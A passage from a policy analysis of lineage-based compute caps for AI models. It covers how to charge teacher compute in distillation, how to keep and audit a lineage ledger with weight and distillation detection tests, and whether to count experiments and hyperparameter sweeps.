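Some current distillation methods are hard to classify as using a frozen or a co-trained teacher. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) studies distillation in which the teacher scores what the student writes. Before that stage, the researchers train the teacher further by reinforcement learning, starting from partial answers. They report 16.4 GPU-hours of student training for their method, against 18.8 and 36.9 for two alternatives, and state that the count excludes preparing the teacher. That is a reasonable way to compare student training. But if the partial answers come from the student, the teacher's extra training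 depends on the student's state, and under Erben and colleagues' test it would probably count toward the student's total.

### Charging a teacher in full or in part

Suppose the teacher model T has a ledger of C, and generating the student's data took q of compute. Full charging adds C + q to the student's ledger. Proportional charging adds sC + q, where s, between 0 and 1, represents how much the student relied on T.

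Full charging adds 3 units to the student's total whether T wrote most of the student's training data or only a dozen answers. The obvious remedy is to set s equal to T's share of the student's training text. If T wrote 90% of the text, it would add 2.7 units, while a dozen answers would add almost nothing.

However, the amount of training text a teacher model supplies is a poor measure of how much the student relies on it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched the reasoning performance of OpenAI's o1-preview after fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples. At a few thousand words each, those examples would be less than a millionth of a large model's pre-training text. If a strong teacher wrote them, a rule that counted the teacher's compute in proportion to the text it supplied would count almost none of it, although the examples greatly improved the student's abilities.

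A share based on the student's improvement would be more relevant, but Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can calculate one. Even with complete records of the teacher, it is exceptionally difficult to establish how its training compute affected the quality of the data it wrote. And if someone did measure the student's improvement, they would have no reliable way to convert it to FLOP. Filtering complicates even q, because a developer may keep only the best of ten or a hundred answers, so the same surviving example can represent ten or a hundred times the compute of writing it once.

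Another option is to spread C over everything the teacher ever produces, as a factory spreads the cost of a machine over its output. Any one student would then inherit almost none of C from a teacher that also serves millions of paying customers, but all of it from a teacher kept for private use. The student's share would also depend on the teacher's future use, which nobody knows when the student's training starts.

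For a cap, a threshold is probably more workable than a calculated share. Below some small amount of teacher output, only q counts toward the student's total, and above it, all of C counts as well. The threshold has to be low because a thousand examples can matter so much. Developers will aim just below it, but at least they can tell before training which side they are on, whereas a calculated share would leave them arguing about legality afterwards.

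Full charging is hardest to defend for a tiny model distilled from a huge one. If T's ledger were exactly 5, T would be legal, but a phone-sized student trained on T's outputs with 0.001 units of compute would be over the limit. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that students commonly lose some of their teacher's properties, although a student can sometimes outperform its teacher. In most cases, then, the cap would permit the stronger model and forbid the weaker one.

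An allowance could fix this. If a student's own training and data generation together took less than, say, a tenth of its teacher's ledger, the student would carry only C. The allowance would have to apply to the total of all such additions since the original teacher, or a long chain of students could add up to a large amount of uncounted training. The allowance wouldn't help with teachers that were already over the limit when the cap began. A model of Grok 4's size, at roughly 50 units, would push every student past a limit of 5. Someone who wants to freeze capabilities may welcome that, but it would also rule out many small and harmless tools.

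### Merged models, web text and paid access

Erben and colleagues count merged models the same way the graph does, counting a shared base model once and adding the separate training of each branch. They make an exception when a developer combines several finished models into one larger model that switches between them. For ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each, they suggest counting 10²⁵, the largest single amount, instead of the 10²⁶ total. They reason that such a model mostly reuses abilities its parts already had.

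They also recognize that a developer could combine one large model with many slightly smaller ones without increasing the compute counted. They consider the maximum practical until there is evidence of abuse, which is reasonable for a reporting threshold that a regulator can revise later. For a prohibition, it would be better to add up the distinct compute, even though merging tends to bring diminishing returns and the sum will overstate the capabilities of some merged models.

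The cut-off is hardest to set for web text, because much of the recent web includes text by AI models, often unlabeled. If every model whose output appears in a web crawl is an ancestor, any developer that trains on the crawl inherits the compute of nearly every popular chatbot and exceeds any low cap before training begins. Erben and colleagues point out that auditors could hardly tell whether a dataset contains AI output, let alone which model wrote it.

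Each definition deals with this differently. The September 2021 date excludes all recent web text from the safe harbour. Under Aguirre's rule, the answer would depend on whether the person who posted a text had changed it significantly, which a crawler cannot detect. Casper and colleagues avoid the problem by exempting openly available resources. A rule with a narrower exemption might count a teacher only if the developer, or someone working on its behalf, obtained the teacher's outputs for use in training. This would cover deliberate distillation but not text that happens to be on the web. Applying it would require knowing who arranged for the text to be produced, so the rule would have to treat data from contractors and affiliates as the developer's own.

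A developer that can reach a teacher model only through a paid interface knows which model it used but not how much compute went into training it. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers made with 17 different models, many of them closed and with undisclosed training compute. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates, documented in an itemised report.

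The queries are fairly easy to estimate, since the developer has paid for them. The supplier's training compute is harder to estimate, because outside estimates of closed models are uncertain and a developer near the cap would prefer the lowest one. A rule could presume that an undisclosed teacher had a ledger at the limit, and let its owner certify a lower figure. Another option is to lower the limit tenfold for any distilled model, similar to what Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for reporting thresholds. This would require no figure for the teacher, but it would treat weak and strong teachers alike.

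### Whether the total tracks capability

A lineage's total compute is worth limiting only if it indicates something about what a model can do. Heim and Koessler argued against counting cumulative compute in 2024 because fine-tuning adds little compute and because the measure lacked an empirical basis, since no scaling law covered a total that includes fine-tuning. They also considered it impractical to measure every fine-tuned version again when downstream companies make so many.

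The argument from size has weakened, since Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute budget. The more serious objection is the lack of a scaling law for total compute, which later research has only partly addressed.

Some of that research concerns how much a model's performance depends on its pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares the scores of base models with the highest scores that post-trained models typically reach for a given amount of pre-training compute. The highest post-trained scores rise with compute much more consistently than base-model scores, which often don't rise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds something similar for chess, where a program can check every move exactly. In its experiments, performance after reinforcement learning could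 be predicted from the model's prediction error in pre-training, so diminishing returns in pre-training carried over to the final result.

*Continually self-improving AI* goes further and takes the result with 1,000 examples to mean that the reasoning ability was already present in the pre-trained weights. On this view, post-training can only draw out abilities that pre-training supplied. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general claim, since it reached superhuman play through reinforcement learning with no pre-training. But Go is a single game with exact rules, and the claim may still be roughly right for language models.

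If so, this is good evidence for counting weight descent. A model made with a small amount of post-training gets most of its ability from the base model, so the compute used in the small run is a poor measure of that ability.

A ledger that adds up a lineage's compute does not show that a FLOP of post-training is worth the same as a FLOP of pre-training. Erben and colleagues examine Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained partly by showing it pairs of better and worse answers. That step took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly an eighty-thousandth of the original training, and raised an aggregate benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. They also cite a much smaller model whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data, which took about 2% of its original compute. Because these steps add so little compute, the ledger captures the base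 model's contribution but misses much of what careful post-training adds.

There is less evidence on data descent. The small model's gain on school mathematics shows that good synthetic data can improve a model a great deal, and the work on distillation shows that students do not inherit all of their teachers' abilities. None of these works relates a student's ability to the compute used to train its teacher.

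The history of large models would not settle the matter either. If each year's leading model learned from the previous year's, and compute grew fivefold each year, all the ancestors together would add at most 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4 to the newest model's own compute, a difference that is hard to detect in benchmark scores. Under a cap the growth stops, and ancestors soon make up most of the total. If three successive models used 2 units each, each taught by the one before, their totals would be 2, 4 and 6 with ancestors counted in full, and the third would be illegal under a limit of 5. A lineage cap that includes data descent therefore acts as a lifetime compute limit for a family of models, and scaling trends from before the cap are a poor guide to how capable the family would become under it.

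### The worked example

By weight descent alone, M2's ledger is 3.5, the total of developer A's runs on the same weights, which is under the limit of 5. But M1 also learned from data that T generated. With data descent and full charging, the 0.5 units for generating it and the 3 for training T bring the ledger to

3.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 7,

which is well over. M1 itself comes to 6, so under this rule A would already have broken the cap before starting on M2. If the rule counted the generation of the data but not the training of T, M2 would be at 4 and legal.

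The published definitions agree for some sources of M1's training data and differ for others. The table leaves out experiments and assumes that people wrote all the other training data before September 2021.

| Source of M1's post-training data | Causal history to 2021 | Aguirre | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own teacher T wrote it | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
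| Another company owns T, and A bought the outputs | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| T wrote it, then people substantially rewrote it | 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| T selected it from text older than September 2021 | 3.5 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |

M2 could be equally capable in the first two rows, yet Casper and colleagues' rule makes it illegal in one and legal in the other. The tight rule gives the same result in all four rows because it does not depend on T. It is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it leaves the distillation loophole fully open.

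Counting more ancestors can make a rule less strict. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the Commission's guidelines make a company that significantly changes someone else's model responsible for the result as its provider. The baseline test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. B's work on M3 took 1 unit. If M1 counts as 2.5 units, B's work is 40% of that, and B becomes the provider. If T and its data are included, M1 counts as 6 units, so B's work is only 17% and falls below the baseline.

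## Keeping and checking a lineage ledger

A lineage cap needs a register in which every model has an entry that points to its ancestors' entries. Under a rule that counts weight and data descent in full, M1's total is 6 units (of 10²⁵ FLOP), which exceeds its limit of 5. The teacher T accounts for 3.5 of those units, so M1 would appear to comply if its entry omitted T.

### The record for one model

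An entry begins with an identifier for the weights, usually a hash. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing even one weight produces a completely different string. Matching hashes show that two parties hold the same model, but a fine-tuned model's hash does not resemble its parent's. Rounding the weights to save memory also changes the hash, although it involves no training, so the ledger needs a rule that lets rounded copies share the original's entry.

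An honest entry for M1 might look like this:

| Field | Entry for M1 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Hash of the final weights | A sealed copy of the weights |
| Weight parents | M0 | Hash of the weights that training started from |
| Data parents | T | Logs of the jobs in which T generated data |
| Other data | Text by human writers | Sources, dates and hashes of the files |
| Compute added | 0.5 for post-training, 0.5 for generating data | Chip logs and counts of the text processed |
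| Total with ancestors | 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 + 3 = 6 | The entries for M0 and T |

The regulator calculates the total from the links, so shared ancestors count only once. The itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose is a good template for the compute row. It lists each activity with its purpose, the calculation behind its figure, and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. Erben and colleagues would also have developers keep the specifications of the chip cluster for each training phase, the share of peak speed it achieved, the training time and the model's architecture.

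### From declaration to audit

Before post-training starts there are no final weights to hash, so A files a provisional entry listing the parents, the data sources and the planned compute. The regulator calculates a total of 6 units and refuses approval. A could instead post-train M0 on human-written data, for a total of 2.5 units. Suppose A declares that plan, gets approval, trains on T's data anyway, and then files M1's hash and the final figures. An auditor can check the amount of compute, the declared descent from M0 and the absence of other parents. The evidence is strongest for the amount of compute, weaker for the descent from M0, and weakest for the absence of other parents.

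For the amount, Erben and colleagues recommend two separate estimates. One uses the hardware method, as in a declaration for a single run. The other is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights active in each step and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model processed. If M0 has 200 billion active weights and trained on 17 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

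They would record the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which lies closer to the lower one. They note that the methods can differ by a factor of two, and they treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. That tolerance is too wide for a cap on lineages, because every descendant inherits the error. If the chip logs implied 4 units for M0 instead of 2, the later model M2 would total 3.5, 4.2 or 5.5 units by weight descent alone, depending on whether the regulator used the lower figure, the harmonic mean or the higher figure. Only the last would exceed the cap, so the rules would have to specify in advance which figure to use.

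A digital signature on the entry proves who filed it and that nobody has changed it since. If each entry also contains the hashes of its parents' entries, revising an ancestor's compute later would invalidate every entry that descends from it. Neither measure shows whether an entry was accurate when it was filed.

Under proof-of-learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer keeps intermediate copies of the weights and a record of the data it used between them. The auditor repeats selected stretches of training to check whether each one leads to the next copy. For M1, this would be good evidence about the starting weights and the compute. It would not expose T, because the auditor repeats the steps with the data files that A supplies, and the arithmetic is the same whoever wrote the text. Thakur and Khoury (2026) add in *Training Leaves Traces* that models already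 in circulation lack the necessary transcripts.

### Parentage records on public repositories

Voluntary records are much worse than the entry above. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the model they started from in an optional field that nobody verifies. In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable parentage data in only 25.8%. Among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had no usable data. Models trained from scratch have no parent to name, but they can explain very little of the gap, because the study classes 99.6% of the site's models as fine-tuned. It also reports that users often copy the field from other repositories or edit it in ways that break the true lineage.

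Some of the missing information can be inferred from models' configuration files and tags. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, by Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), covers 317,133 language models, for which more than half of the licence and reuse method fields were empty. The reuse method is how someone made the new model from the old one. A ledger needs it because fine-tuning adds compute and merging adds a parent, while rounding the weights does neither. Predicting the missing values increased the number of traceable chains of reuse from 31,795 to 131,788.

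Free-text model descriptions can also help identify a model's parent. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a program that picked the first model mentioned in each model's description found the right parent in 54% of 2,055 test cases, compared with 44% for a trained method that used the network of links between models. A regulator could use such guesses to choose which models to audit, but they are not evidence of how much compute was used to train a model.

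### Testing descent from the weights

In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Statistical profiles of the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models usually score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied it, the analysis disappeared from the group's website, and no neutral party was able to rerun the calculation. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool for such disputes. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes and compares the sample with stored samples from 37 well-known base models.

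They tested it on models whose developers had documented the parentage. The tool identified the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The test was small, and the tool's own makers ran it. Even if the comparisons were independent, zero false alarms in 107 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, checking a model against all 37 base models, none of them related to it, would produce about one false parent on average.

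The tool can also estimate the proportions of a merger. For one model whose maker had published a mix of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It needs a list of candidate parents, and if the list is incomplete, it assigns weight to more distant ancestors. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. This is a significant gap, because a ledger has to count such expansion.

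Thakur and Khoury use a different signal. Most language models consist of blocks that each add a correction to the data passing through. Multiplying a block's output and input weights gives a matrix, part of which looks similar in every trained model. The test subtracts that part and compares what remains, scoring related models near 1 and unrelated ones near 0. Among small language models, every descendant scored at least 0.855 and every unrelated model at most 0.004. Among public models compared with Llama 2, two fine-tuned versions scored above 0.99 and seven independently trained models at most 0.0004. CodeLlama, which had long further training, scored 0.336. Heavy further training weakens the signal, so the descendants that add the most compute are the hardest to trace.

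Reordering a model's internal parts to disguise it defeated simpler comparisons but not this score. The score works only on models of the same shape. It is also symmetric, so it cannot show which of two models came first, though dated entries in a register usually would. Two models that share a parent also score high against each other, so a match does not prove that one descends from the other.

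This matters because a developer may gain by naming a real but more distant ancestor. If A declared M0 instead of M1 as the parent of M2, M2's total would drop from 7 to 3. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) considers a similar case, in which someone falsely presents a model's grandparent as its parent to get undeserved credit. In that paper, an authority with access to both models' weights compares them to check for a direct link.

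An auditor who can't get a model's weights has to work from its outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether two models' answers agree more often than those of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of all descendants, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were descendants. The largest model had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) correlates a suspect model's text with the order of the parent's training data, because later training examples leave a stronger trace than earlier ones. If developers had to record that order in a ledger, auditors could run this test routinely.

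### Testing for a hidden teacher

Weight tests would confirm that M1 descends from M0, but they cannot detect T. A distilled student that starts from other weights inherits none of its teacher's. In Thakur and Khoury's test, such students scored 0.002 on average, no higher than unrelated models, so evidence of distillation has to come from what the student learned.

The most detailed recent study is by Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and measure how much better the suspect model predicts each teacher's answers than an earlier model from the same family does. The candidate with the largest improvement is the likely teacher. When they looked only at how well the suspect predicted the answers, without comparing it to the earlier model, they never identified two of the three teachers in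 their controlled tests.

With the earlier model as a reference, the method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students trained for the test, and from ten candidates for seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In a separate test, 32 training examples were enough to leave a detectable trace. A ledger would suit this method because M0's entry supplies the reference model and the register supplies the candidate teachers, including T if A declared T's training last year.

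An auditor also has to decide whether a model had a teacher at all, and the results on that question are much weaker. The true teacher was among the candidates in half the test cases, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The test's accuracy was 82.9% for new students of teachers used to calibrate it, but 60.5% for new teachers. With an unfamiliar teacher, it also named the wrong model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. It detected only one of seven students of Llama 3.3, which does not write out long reasoning.

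Several ordinary circumstances defeat the method:

- When the researchers had only DeepSeek-R1's final answers and not its reasoning, they identified it as the teacher in none of the cases. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, so a regulator would need the power to demand it.
- Unusual instructions to the teacher change the style of its answers. In one such test, accuracy in naming the teacher fell from 100% to 50%, and a correction brought it back to 75%.
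- The study covers students with a single teacher in the last stage of training. It leaves open what happens with several teachers, or with training on a teacher's text earlier on. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025), which looks for individual training examples, also reports weaker results for pre-training data.
- A teacher missing from the list of candidates cannot come out as the match.

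Chen and Du (2026) test for distillation more directly in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*. They train some models on the teacher's reasoning and others without it, then check which group the suspect model resembles. The test caught every distilled model with a 2% false-alarm rate, but they tried it on only one teacher and one type of small student model. Even if that rate held for large models, auditing 1,000 honest developers would falsely flag about 20. A positive result would justify opening A's logs, but should not decide the case alone.

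Erben and colleagues suggest a cruder check, estimating pre-training compute from a model's benchmark scores. A model that scores far better than expected from its ledger might have an undeclared ancestor or better algorithms, so such a result is also only a reason to look further.

### A ledger that only grows

Nobody can undo past computation, so a family's total never falls. If A spent 0.25 units a month updating M0, which starts at 2, the family would reach the limit of 5 after a year. Erben and colleagues expect that developers may move towards continuous training, with no clear start or end. A lineage cap is easier to apply to such training than a cap on runs, but every model trained this way would eventually reach the cap, and nobody could then train it further, even to fix a dangerous flaw. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, if it does not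 also make the model more capable. They admit that such work is hard to distinguish from other training, and would require developers to justify each exemption in a form that auditors can check.

A model trained from random weights starts with an empty ledger, so Developer A can abandon a family at 5 units and train a new model with 5 more, as often as it can afford to. The cap limits the compute accumulated in one model but does not limit a developer's total compute. It also makes developers repeat training they have already done.

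The new model would inherit all 5 units if it learned from the old one's outputs. Developers will be tempted to hide such a link, and more so as the family ages, because the hidden parent's total grows. Continuing to train the old weights under a new name is risky, since auditors can compare weights fairly reliably. Distilling the old model into a new one is much harder to detect, so a lineage cap encourages developers to distill old models rather than reuse their weights, and auditors often cannot check for distillation.

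One reply is to discount old compute. If each entry keeps a fraction r of its value each year, a job that used w FLOP a years ago counts as w × rᵃ. With r = ½, T's 3 units from last year count as 1.5, and M1 falls from 6 to 4.5, under the limit of 5. But a family that uses x units every year approaches a total of x/(1 − r), so it can use 2.5 units a year forever without exceeding the limit. Discounting therefore turns the cap into a limit on yearly compute, as a time limit on adding up runs also does.

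The model also retains what it learned from the old compute. A better argument for writing off compute is that algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI cites, about 1 unit today achieves what 3 units did last year. But by the same argument, the cap must fall threefold each year to hold capability steady. After a year, a family that had used its whole allowance of 5 would count as 1.67 against a cap of 1.67, with no room to grow. Writing off compute makes room for more training only if the regulator accepts more capable models.

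Raising a cap fivefold, to match a year's growth at the frontier, has the same effect on an old family as writing off four-fifths of its ledger. Erben and colleagues want the European reporting threshold to follow the frontier so that it catches the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but a cap that followed the frontier would not restrain it.

A ledger can also write off past compute all at once. Casper and colleagues exempt openly available resources, but suggest that regulators might still count those the developer released within about six months before starting a new model. Under a cap, this exemption would reward a developer for publishing its base model and waiting about six months to build on it.

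The other reply is a separate allowance for further training. It could follow the 15% rule of Pistillo and Villalobos, or California's SB 1047, which set a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning a model already covered by its main threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

A 15% allowance on a family's 5 units would be 0.75 units. If the family gets this once, the cap is 5.75, and developers will plan for that from the start. If it gets 15% of its current total every year, the total can double in about five years. If every new version gets its own allowance, a developer can get more compute by releasing versions more often. A single allowance that covers only repairs would loosen the cap least, but the regulator would have to judge what counts as a repair, and a cap on FLOP was supposed to avoid such judgements.

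## Experiments, abandoned runs and hyperparameter sweeps

This year developer A used 8 units of compute (of 10²⁵ FLOP each) on experiments and 1 unit on a run that it abandoned. Together that is three times what it used for M1's pre-training, data generation and post-training. A ledger that counts weight and data descent in full still leaves out all 9 units, because none of this work supplied weights or training text for M1. The developer did learn from it which settings and methods to use, and people disagree about whether a cap should count compute that contributes only knowledge.

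### Work outside the final run

Developers do several kinds of training that never reaches a user:

- A scaling experiment trains a series of small models with the same recipe, each larger than the last. Researchers fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a much larger model would perform.
- A trial run, which engineers often call a derisking run, tests the recipe for a large run at a smaller size or for a shorter time, so that faults appear while they are still cheap.
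- A failed run ends because something breaks, for instance when the prediction error suddenly climbs and doesn't recover. An abandoned run may still be working, but its developer stops it because the results disappoint or a better idea has come along.
- A discarded branch starts from a checkpoint of the main run, tries something different and goes unused. It shares its early training with the final model.
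- A hyperparameter sweep trains many variants that differ only in the settings that people choose before training.

In most sweeps, the developer trains small variants, copies the settings of the best one, and discards all the models. But a developer can also train full-size variants and release the best one, using the sweep to choose the weights as well as the settings.

### How much compute it takes

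Developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so the figures are estimates. Epoch AI based its 2024 estimate for OpenAI on press reports of documents that the company had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion for research and development altogether.

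Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs of the models that OpenAI released up to early 2025, leaving out derisking runs. GPT-4.5 was the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI assumed that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges together give about $130 million, and the high ends about $1.2 billion. The central estimate for all the final runs was about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the $5 billion.

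Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026 and had to disclose their research and development compute. MiniMax had spent $141 million in a year and Z.ai $216 million. Denain and Wu converted the FLOP of each released model into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × fraction of it achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

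The calculation was repeated 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and each company's spending was matched to the models it released about a quarter later. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes their experiments. The figures also measure spending, whereas a cap would measure FLOP. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. If it bought half as many, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 17.5% of the FLOP.

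An older estimate is much lower. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, put the total compute for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, with a median of 2.2. They had four pieces of evidence:

- The smaller versions of GPT-3 took about 14% as much compute as the main run, which sets a minimum for that model.
- Smaller models took about 63% of the compute in the BLOOM project, which built an open multilingual model.
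- The developers of Meta's OPT-175B put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- One estimate for all of Meta's AI infrastructure had experiments using half as much compute as training.

The upper end of 4 reflects a judgement that several large experiments might come before a run. The median is the geometric mean of the range's two ends (√(1.2 × 4) ≈ 2.2).

In the same terms, the newer figures imply totals of about 10 times the final runs at OpenAI, 8 at Z.ai and 4.4 at MiniMax, all above Cottier and colleagues' range. Part of the gap arises because Cottier and colleagues studied what it takes to develop one model, whereas the company figures include research for future models and for products that were never released. Practice has probably also changed since the period covered by the older evidence, which mostly concerns models from 2020 to 2022. Developer A is not unusual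 by comparison, as its pre-training and post-training this year took 2.5 of its 12 units, or 21%.

### Who would count it

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which sets out how leading AI developers would measure training compute, excludes discarded versions and branches because information from them is "not explicitly included in the final model". It also excludes recomputation, which here means recalculating intermediate results that the training program discarded to save memory. This exclusion is harmless because a developer with more memory would get the same model without the extra operations. The exclusion doesn't cover repeating a failed run.

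Erben and colleagues also recommend not counting discarded branches and failed experiments. They regard this work as advancing the field as a whole, and compare it to the insights from earlier research that every new model uses without anyone counting them.

The European Commission (2025) starts from a wider rule in its guidelines on the AI Act. Developers should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, but not compute that helped "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples of excluded compute are failed experiments in generating data and exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the act on them.

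Aguirre's cut-off at human contributions has a similar effect. A losing trial counts in principle, because the developer would have copied its settings if it had won, but the cut-off excludes it if a person chose the winner.

Casper and colleagues want discarded work counted, arguing that the industry's exclusions would let developers strategically omit large parts of their development from oversight. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues takes a middle position, treating large hyperparameter searches as training. For work too small to show up in a compute count, it restricts the research itself and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations.

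The Forum, the Commission, and Erben and colleagues all wrote about reporting thresholds. A cap with the same exclusions would not limit the largest part of a developer's spending.

### Selection as a form of training

A sweep tries many starting points or settings and keeps whichever gives the lowest error. Like training, it is a search for a better model. The Commission already counts the compute for this kind of search when it involves data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. A developer who trains 100 models in a sweep also needs all of them to find the best one, yet the Commission would exempt their compute if a person had read the results and drawn conclusions from them.

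Suppose a developer trains four full-size copies of a model from different random starting weights, using 5 units of compute on each, and releases the best. A rule that counts only the compute used to produce the released weights would count 5 units, but it would count 20 if the developer had instead released a model made by averaging the four copies' weights.

Picking the luckiest of several equal runs improves a model very little. If luck follows a normal distribution, the best of four results is on average about 1 standard deviation better than the mean, and the best of 800 about 3.2. Pistillo and Villalobos report a 1% chance variation in prediction error. If that is one standard deviation, the best of four runs has about 1% less error than the average. By the scaling law behind their 15% rule, a single run with about 7% more compute (0.99^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.07) would give the same improvement,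 while running four times takes 300% more. Even picking the best of 800 full-size runs would improve the model only as much as using 24% more compute in a single run.

Sweeps over settings are far more productive, because the differences between settings are not just luck, and a setting that works best in small models may also work in a large one. If A's experiments had produced the whole threefold yearly gain that MIRI cites, M0's 2 units would achieve what took 6 units a year earlier. A 6-unit run would have broken the cap, but A would have got the same result legally because the experiments didn't count.

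Population-based training combines hyperparameter search and training. Many copies of a model train side by side, and at intervals a program replaces the weakest copies with duplicates of the strongest and slightly alters the duplicates' settings. If 20 copies go through ten rounds, each using 0.01 units per round, the chips perform 2 units of compute in total. Tracing the winner's weights back leads through only one copy in each round, so weight descent counts only 0.1 units.

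The Frontier Model Forum's rule would treat the other 1.9 units as spent on discarded versions. But the program compared all 20 copies in every round to decide which weights to continue, so all 2 units helped shape the result. Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run includes search methods and would cover the whole process. No person intervened, so Aguirre's definition would also cover it, and the Commission's exemption for human lessons would not apply.

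An exemption for human choice gives developers a reason to have someone approve a program's ranking so that the trials behind it no longer count. It would be harder to avoid the cap this way if a trial counted whenever the developer would have released its weights, or continued training them, had it won. This test covers the 20 copies in population-based training and the four full-size runs, but not hundreds of small models trained only to find good settings. Developers' intentions are hard to prove, but an auditor could presume that any trial with the same size and design as the released model was a candidate for release.

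### What an abandoned run leaves behind

An abandoned run usually leaves a checkpoint. If A loads that checkpoint next year and trains it further, the 1 unit belongs in the new model's ledger by ordinary weight descent, and almost every published rule would count it. But A may have kept no record of a run that didn't count when it ended. An exempt run therefore still needs an entry in the register, with a hash of its last checkpoint and a compute figure that the regulator adds to the total if the weights are used again. The regulator could use the same entry if A merged the old weights into another model or used the abandoned model as a teacher. Requiring A to delete the checkpoint would be a weaker safeguard, because nobody can prove that no copy survives.

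A run can be valuable even if no weights remain, because its developer learns what not to repeat. Denain and Wu describe how such knowledge reaches other companies. Researchers publish and gossip, rivals study a model's behaviour or train on its outputs, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough. A rival that learns what works can skip much of the experimenting.

If so, companies behind the frontier should devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was about the same. Denain and Wu consider estimates for three companies, with wide error margins, too little evidence to decide the matter.

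Under a lineage cap, experiments are hard to count fairly because knowledge spreads. If A publishes the results of its 800 experiments and B uses them, B benefits from 8 units that count only toward A's total. Two equally capable models could then have totals that differ by 8 units, more than the limit of 5. This supports Erben and colleagues' view that experiments belong to the field and not to any one model. But results that A keeps secret benefit only A, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their best results secret.

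Counting experiments toward a cap would also discourage them. Some supporters of a cap would welcome this, since experiments produce some of the algorithmic gains that weaken it, but it is unclear how much it would slow those gains. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 pre-training innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that needed substantial resources, the compute required doubled every year. Even so, Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would hold back such innovation.

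### How the unit changes the question

Under a cap on single runs, whether to count experiments matters only if a whole sweep counts as one run. Otherwise, each experiment is a separate run, and A's average experiment takes 0.01 units.

If a cap counts a model's lineage, someone has to decide whether each experiment contributed to that model. That requires a rule about weights, human judgement or knowledge, each of which has the gaps described above. An auditor would also have to tell experiments from other training. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, an exemption for experiments would cover about nine-tenths of research and development spending, and a developer could pass off a large undeclared run as another experiment.

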